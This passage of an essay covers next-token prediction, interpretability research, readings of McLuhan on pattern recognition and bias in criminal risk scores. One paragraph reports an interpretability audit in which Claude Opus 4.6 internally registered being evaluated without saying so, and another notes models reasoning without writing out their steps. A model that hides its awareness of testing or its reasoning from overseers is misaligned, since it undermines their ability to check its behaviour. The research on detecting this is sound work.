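Here zᵢ is the score of entry i, pᵢ is its probability, n is the number of entries, and exp(z) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Suppose the vocabulary had only three entries, "river", "trade" and "school", and the text so far was "The town grew because of the". If the model scores them 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software then takes the most likely entry, or picks one at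 random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Predicting the next token is formally classification. A classifier returns either one of a fixed set of labels or a probability for each label, and a language model returns a probability for each possible next token every time it runs. Its early training also resembles that of an image classifier, except that the correct label is the token that came next in an existing text. Nobody has to label the examples, although people wrote most of the text.

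Next-token prediction resembles classification less closely in how the labels are used. An image classifier uses the label "terrier" to say what a photograph shows, whereas a language model's labels are possible continuations of a text. "River" and "trade" may both be good continuations of the same sentence, though neither is a category the sentence belongs to. Each choice also builds on the previous ones, and ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can form about 10⁴⁷ different sequences, which nobody listed in advance. Developers now then train models further by rewarding whole answers or finished tasks, after which the probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how an existing text would continue.

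Language models also do much of their work before producing a token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that language models have a small set of internal representations available for report and flexible reasoning, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. Some of this reasoning never appears in the output. A chess player likewise chooses from a finite list of legal moves at every turn, and calling the player a classifier of positions would be true but not very informative. "Classifier" accurately describes how a current model produces one token, but it explains very little about how the model gets through a long proof or repairs a program.

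### Reading learned criteria

Stevens gave a good example of a written criterion. If a machine reads the letters a, c, o, u, i in an English word, the "o" must be a misread "q", because no acceptable English word contains that sequence. Anyone can follow this rule and guess where it might fail, for instance on a foreign surname. The nine-cell weights are nearly as easy to follow, and looking at them is enough to explain the mistake about the bar in the left column.

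The criteria in a large network are visible only as billions of numbers. Rosenblatt saw part of this difficulty in 1958, when he noted that the perceptron's memory was spread over many cells, so that removing some of them would slightly weaken everything it had learned without erasing any one distinction. This makes the perceptron more reliable, but it also means that an inspector can't find the rule for squares in any one place.

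Interpretability researchers try to work out what such numbers do. The team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent years trying to break networks into understandable parts and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has turned more to work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar turn at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

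Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, thinks the outlook for understanding networks may be far better than he once feared. One early puzzle was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames flaws in early network designs and weak tools. In a redesigned version of one such network, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none. He also argues that many odd combinations come from how a neuron developed. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

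Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 per cent of neuron responses have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures are preliminary, and he says they depend on what counts as a single thing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to models with unpublished designs. Goodfire also has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports talks between Goodfire and OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership.

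Even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, knowing what each one responds to isn't enough to explain why a model gave a particular answer, because the answer also depends on how the neurons act in combination. His results do make it harder to argue that learned features are unreadable in principle. The difficulty may be only that there are so many of them, a problem that automated tools can reduce.

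Another approach is to translate a model's internal state into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a list of internal numbers, and a second copy to recover the numbers from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description has probably kept much of what the numbers encoded. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model internally represented itself as being under evaluation, though its output did not mention this.

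Such tools matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. But the translator is also a trained network, with criteria that nobody wrote. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies by other methods, such as varying the prompt.

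## How readers have applied the claim to machine learning

McLuhan, who died in 1980, was describing how people respond to too much information. Readers who apply his claim to machine learning are extending it, and some of their extensions contradict one another. His style makes conflicting readings easy. The psychologist Howard Gardner, who returned to McLuhan's books to understand AI, writes in *Marshall McLuhan* that there is "no way to give a full and accurate précis" of them.

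### What McLuhan expected of computers

William Kuhns, who compiled the dictionary of quotations, has tried to read everything McLuhan wrote, published or not. He reports in *The Fourth Brain* (2024) that he found only one mention of artificial intelligence by name. It is in the name of Marvin Minsky's laboratory at MIT, which McLuhan gives when introducing a quotation from Minsky in a draft of a 1978 speech. Kuhns has not found the word "algorithm".

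In a 1966 discussion with the journalist Mike Wallace, McLuhan said that the real job of computers in future would be "pure discovery", not retrieval. He explained that when people can recall things at very high speed, those things take on "a new mythic and structural meaning". This comes close to connecting computers to his claim about pattern recognition, but the computer's part is mainly to recall things quickly, and a person still does the noticing. For example, a historian who can call up a century of grain prices in a second may notice something that a slower search would have hidden.

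A remark in *Understanding Media* comes closer to machine learning. McLuhan wrote that a computer now notes each stick of chewing gum a person reaches for and "translates our least gesture into a new probability curve". This fairly describes what advertising systems do with a shopper's purchases, but he was writing about gathering data and didn't call it pattern recognition. He foresaw machines that would predict behaviour from records. None of the passages Kuhns collects describes a machine that works out its own criteria from examples.

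Kuhns goes much further, reading McLuhan as proposing that advanced computers will become a fourth brain, added to the three that the neuroscientist Paul MacLean described in humans, each built on the one before. In *McLuhan on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), Kuhns arranges McLuhan's probes as material for a play in which McLuhan meets Alan Turing in a Cambridge student flat in 1934. He calls this speculative work a "guessembly".

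### Language models and school subjects

Gordon Gow, a communication scholar at the University of Alberta, makes the most favourable case in *6 ways AI can partner with us in creative inquiry*, written for The Conversation and republished by Science 2.0 as *Marshall McLuhan Hated TV But He Might Like AI* (14 June 2025). He argues that language models disrupt the boundaries between disciplines, and that teachers who simply ban or embrace them may miss a deeper change that McLuhan predicted sixty years ago. He relies on a line from the last chapter of *Understanding Media*, in which McLuhan wrote that automation "ends subjects in the world of learning" as well as jobs.

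Gow addresses the claim about pattern recognition directly. He writes that McLuhan "foresaw that computing would enable new forms of pattern recognition", which would demand more integrative thinking. But McLuhan usually credited electric speed in general, and television at least as much as the computer. Gow's wording also leaves unclear whether the computer or the student recognises the patterns.

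McLuhan's prediction was about people, and a language model that works across disciplines doesn't show that its users do. If a pupil asks a model why a port grew, it will probably connect the river, the grain trade and the town's history in a single paragraph. The pupil may then see the connection, or may copy the paragraph into an essay without seeing it. Separate subjects also still exist. Universities mostly hire, teach and examine by department, and the models learned a good deal from texts that specialists in those departments wrote.

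Gow's practical advice doesn't depend on the forecast, so a teacher could accept it and still think McLuhan was wrong about subjects. Gow borrows the idea of the "adjacent possible", the opportunities that open up when people combine existing ideas and technologies, and he does not want AI to replace human intelligence.

### Classifying as a way of recognising patterns

Scott Hawley's *Noticing a Pattern* (2026), an excerpt from an unfinished book on classification that he first drafted in June 2020, uses McLuhan's line about overload from *Counterblast* as an epigraph. Hawley's argument undermines that line, though he does not set out to refute McLuhan. "When we classify," he writes, "we are noticing and identifying patterns." John Wilkins also treats classification and pattern recognition as one activity, and his view raises the same difficulty for McLuhan's claim.

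His main example is the convolutional network, a common kind of image classifier. It slides a small grid of weights across a picture and gives a high output wherever the patch under the grid resembles the pattern in the weights. The nine-cell program for vertical bars failed when the bar stood in the wrong column, but the same grid would find the bar in any column if it were slid across a larger picture. Later layers combine lines into eyes and noses, and then combine those into faces. The last step reduces the whole picture to one point, its category.

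Hawley also quotes the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who held that categories exist "to provide maximum information with the least cognitive effort". This point damages McLuhan's claim more than the one about networks. If Rosch is right, people already cope with too much information by sorting it into categories, so anyone who stopped doing so under overload would lose their best way of coping. Blair's early modern readers, with their topical notebooks and indexes, behaved much as Rosch would expect.

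Pattern recognition can also fail in ways that McLuhan's slogans leave out. Models trained on ImageNet learned to identify the tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with, by the human fingers underneath it. Hawley also describes a 1970 experiment in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens in darkness except for periods among vertical lines. The kittens could not see the edge of a tabletop and had to feel for it. Hawley concludes that nobody can notice a pattern without first developing a detector for it, which casts doubt on McLuhan's assurance that "anybody can spot the configuration."

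Still, even if all classifying involves patterns, as Hawley argues, people may recognize some patterns without classifying. A listener can hear that a tune is speeding up without deciding what kind of tune it is. Hawley could reply that "speeding up" is also a category, but then "category" would cover anything a person might notice. McLuhan was objecting to something narrower, such as the fixed subjects on a school timetable.

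### Pattern recognition as a human power

Adam Pugen gives the claim its most sympathetic philosophical treatment in *Reclaiming Communication from Information*. The paper is undated, but it cites a talk of 15 March 2025, and its publisher, the Lyceum Institute, had it online in 2026.

Pugen objects to the idea that communicating is just sending data and traces the idea's modern form to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow designed a device to help anti-aircraft gunners. They described pilot, gunner and machine in the same mathematical terms, as systems that correct themselves using feedback about the effects of their actions. In Pugen's view, television later drew its viewers into a similar feedback loop, and digital media continued it.

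Pugen contrasts this with *Take Today*, where McLuhan and Nevitt described feedback as "too slow" and called for knowledge "based on pattern recognition of process". He takes them to mean that people can step outside the loop and see how it shapes them. He also quotes their remark that gaps between processes become "prime sources of discovery". In their opening paragraph, which *McLuhan's New Sciences* (2023) reproduces, they contrast this view of gaps with that of classifiers: "To naïve classifiers a gap is merely empty."

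Pugen draws on the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati to distinguish people from machines. Donati holds that a person, unlike an artificial mind, can relate to his or her own relationships. For example, a woman who looks after her ill father can ask what being his daughter requires of her and change how she treats him.

Wiener's device calculated where an enemy plane was going to be, so it already offered a kind of knowledge in advance of action. A language model also uses past patterns to predict what comes next. The contrast between feedback and anticipation therefore doesn't separate people from machines. Donati's criterion might, but Pugen gives no test for deciding whether a particular system meets it. The criterion also requires much more than McLuhan's "grasping interrelationships" did, since current models can explain how a port's river and grain trade are related whether or not they meet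 it.

McLuhan's own view gives Pugen some support. In a passage of *Understanding Media* quoted by Kuhns, he wrote that computers were "highly specialized at present" and lacked "the full process of interrelation that makes for consciousness". The words "at present" allow for change. He added that even a conscious computer would still be an extension of human consciousness, as a telescope is an extension of the eyes. So he thought that computers would remain extensions of people whatever they became able to do, a view that does not rule out their recognising patterns.

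### Print, computing and the two halves of the brain

Jamie Stantonian's history *McGilchrist and McLuhan* (2026) suggests a much less hopeful place for computing. It starts from a 1978 essay in which McLuhan connected print culture with the brain's left hemisphere, which he considered analytical and linear. He connected the right hemisphere with seeing things all at once. Stantonian traces this contrast back to McLuhan's 1943 thesis and the quarrel it describes between grammarians, who connect things, and dialecticians, who divide them.

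The key figure in his account is Peter Ramus, a sixteenth-century logician who used printed diagrams and tables to divide ideas into units and classify them. Logic became something to arrange on a page, and Ramus's followers could treat words as tokens to manipulate. This makes Ramus sound rather like an early programmer, which fits Stantonian's subtitle, *Computational Society and Its Future*.

Iain McGilchrist, the psychiatrist whose work on the brain's hemispheres Stantonian compares with McLuhan's, wrote that AI could "be seen as replicating the functions of the left hemisphere at frightening speed" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2024). The left hemisphere, he said, "manipulates tokens or symbols for aspects of experience". If he is right, computing continues the work of print, and McLuhan was wrong to think classification was ending when it was only becoming faster.

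McLuhan put electronic media on the other side, writing in the same 1978 essay that the electronic age might be "the first serious threat to the dominance of the left hemisphere" since the fifth century BC, as Kuhns records. A letter that Kuhns dates to 1968 may reconcile the two views. In it, McLuhan complained that "left-hemisphere people" were out of touch with the results of their own electric technologies. On this reading, programmers could think like Ramus and still build machines that push everyone else towards seeing things whole. The reading is ingenious, but it would make McLuhan's theory compatible with almost any fact about how computers work.

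The comparison with Ramus fits older software better than neural networks. Berry (2026), in *Vector Theory*, argues that computation has moved beyond the symbolic paradigm, in which a person could in principle read and trace the code, and that the hidden layer is now a structure of numerical weights. His argument bears on McLuhan's claim, though it isn't about it. Nobody assigns the weights inside a language model to headings, as Ramus did with ideas. The model still takes in and puts out tokens from a fixed list, so McGilchrist's description fits its input and output better than the processing between them.

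The brain science is the weakest part of the case, and Stantonian's history of Ramus doesn't depend on it. *Iain McGilchrist's Naturalized Metaphysics*, in Philosophy Now, explains that researchers found no clear division of labour between the hemispheres, since both process language, emotion, abstract reasoning and vision. McGilchrist accepts this but argues that the hemispheres differ in how they attend to the world, one narrowly and the other broadly. Even if he is right about brains, it wouldn't follow that reading print strengthens one hemisphere or that a computer resembles it.

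Stantonian's essay also appears in a collection by Grabbe, Andrew McLuhan (Marshall's grandson) and Held (2026). In the same collection, Jörg Burbach writes about AI in games and Courtney Jade de Villiers writes about algorithms in modern conflicts. Their titles refer to the "temperature" of media and to Marshall McLuhan's tetrads, the four questions he asked about any medium, but not to pattern recognition.

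### Sorting people

*A Sea of Data* (Steyerl, 2018) quotes an internal US National Security Agency column from 2011 or 2012 whose author complained of "drowning (not waving) in a sea of data". The agency responded by searching the data for patterns. Steyerl doesn't cite McLuhan, but this closely resembles the sequence he described, in which overload leads to pattern recognition. She is much more suspicious than McLuhan of where it leads, because whoever separates signal from noise also decides which people count.

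In one of her examples, analysts at the consulting firm Booz Allen were studying the guests of a luxury hotel chain and found that teenagers from a wealthy Middle Eastern country often stayed there. The finding was true, but the analysts took it for an error in the data because it didn't fit their idea of a likely guest.

Steyerl's chapter appears in *Pattern Discrimination* (Apprich, Chun and colleagues, 2018), a book about the ties between "discrimination" as a technical term for telling patterns apart and discrimination against people. In another chapter, Florian Cramer cites ProPublica's 2016 investigation of a program that scored how likely defendants were to commit further crimes. ProPublica examined the scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Only 20 per cent of those the program predicted would commit violent crimes went on to do so. The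 program wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

The program's questionnaire didn't ask about race, but an old category like race can still affect a score, for example through crime records. Police who patrol poor neighbourhoods more heavily will record more crime there, and software that learns from those records will direct police back to the same neighbourhoods.

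Northpointe, the company behind the scores, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for black and white defendants. Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| Later rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Marked high risk | 60 | 20 |
| Marked high risk and rearrested | 36 | 12 |
| Marked high risk but not rearrested | 24 | 8 |

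A high-risk mark is right 60 per cent of the time in each group. But of the people who are never rearrested, the program wrongly marks 24 out of 50 in group A, or 48 per cent, and 8 out of 80 in group B, or 10 per cent. When rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect program generally can't make its marks equally reliable and also keep its error rates equal. ProPublica's figures therefore don't prove by themselves that the program was badly made. People in group A are still wrongly marked more often, and if heavier policing produced their higher rearrest rate, the program's marks also reflect that policing.

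The case against the Florida scores applies to classification in general, with or without machine learning, because a clerk with a paper form could produce the same table. Computers add scale and, in this case, secrecy, because Northpointe kept its method a trade secret.

McLuhan himself worried about records. Kuhns reports that in 1967 he described the computerised "dossier bank" as a gossip column that allows no erasure of early mistakes. In *From Cliché to Archetype* (1970), McLuhan wrote that the more data banks record about people, "the less we exist". Kuhns notes that he also claimed, on the same page, that data banks know more about people than the people do themselves. By 1979, in an article that Kuhns quotes, McLuhan suggested that at the speed of light a person is only "an item in the data bank".

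These remarks are in tension with the claim that classification yields to pattern recognition, because a data bank is a filing system, and McLuhan expected it to grow. They also differ from what Steyerl and Cramer say, because he feared that everyone would lose a private identity and didn't consider in these passages that the files might treat some groups worse than others.
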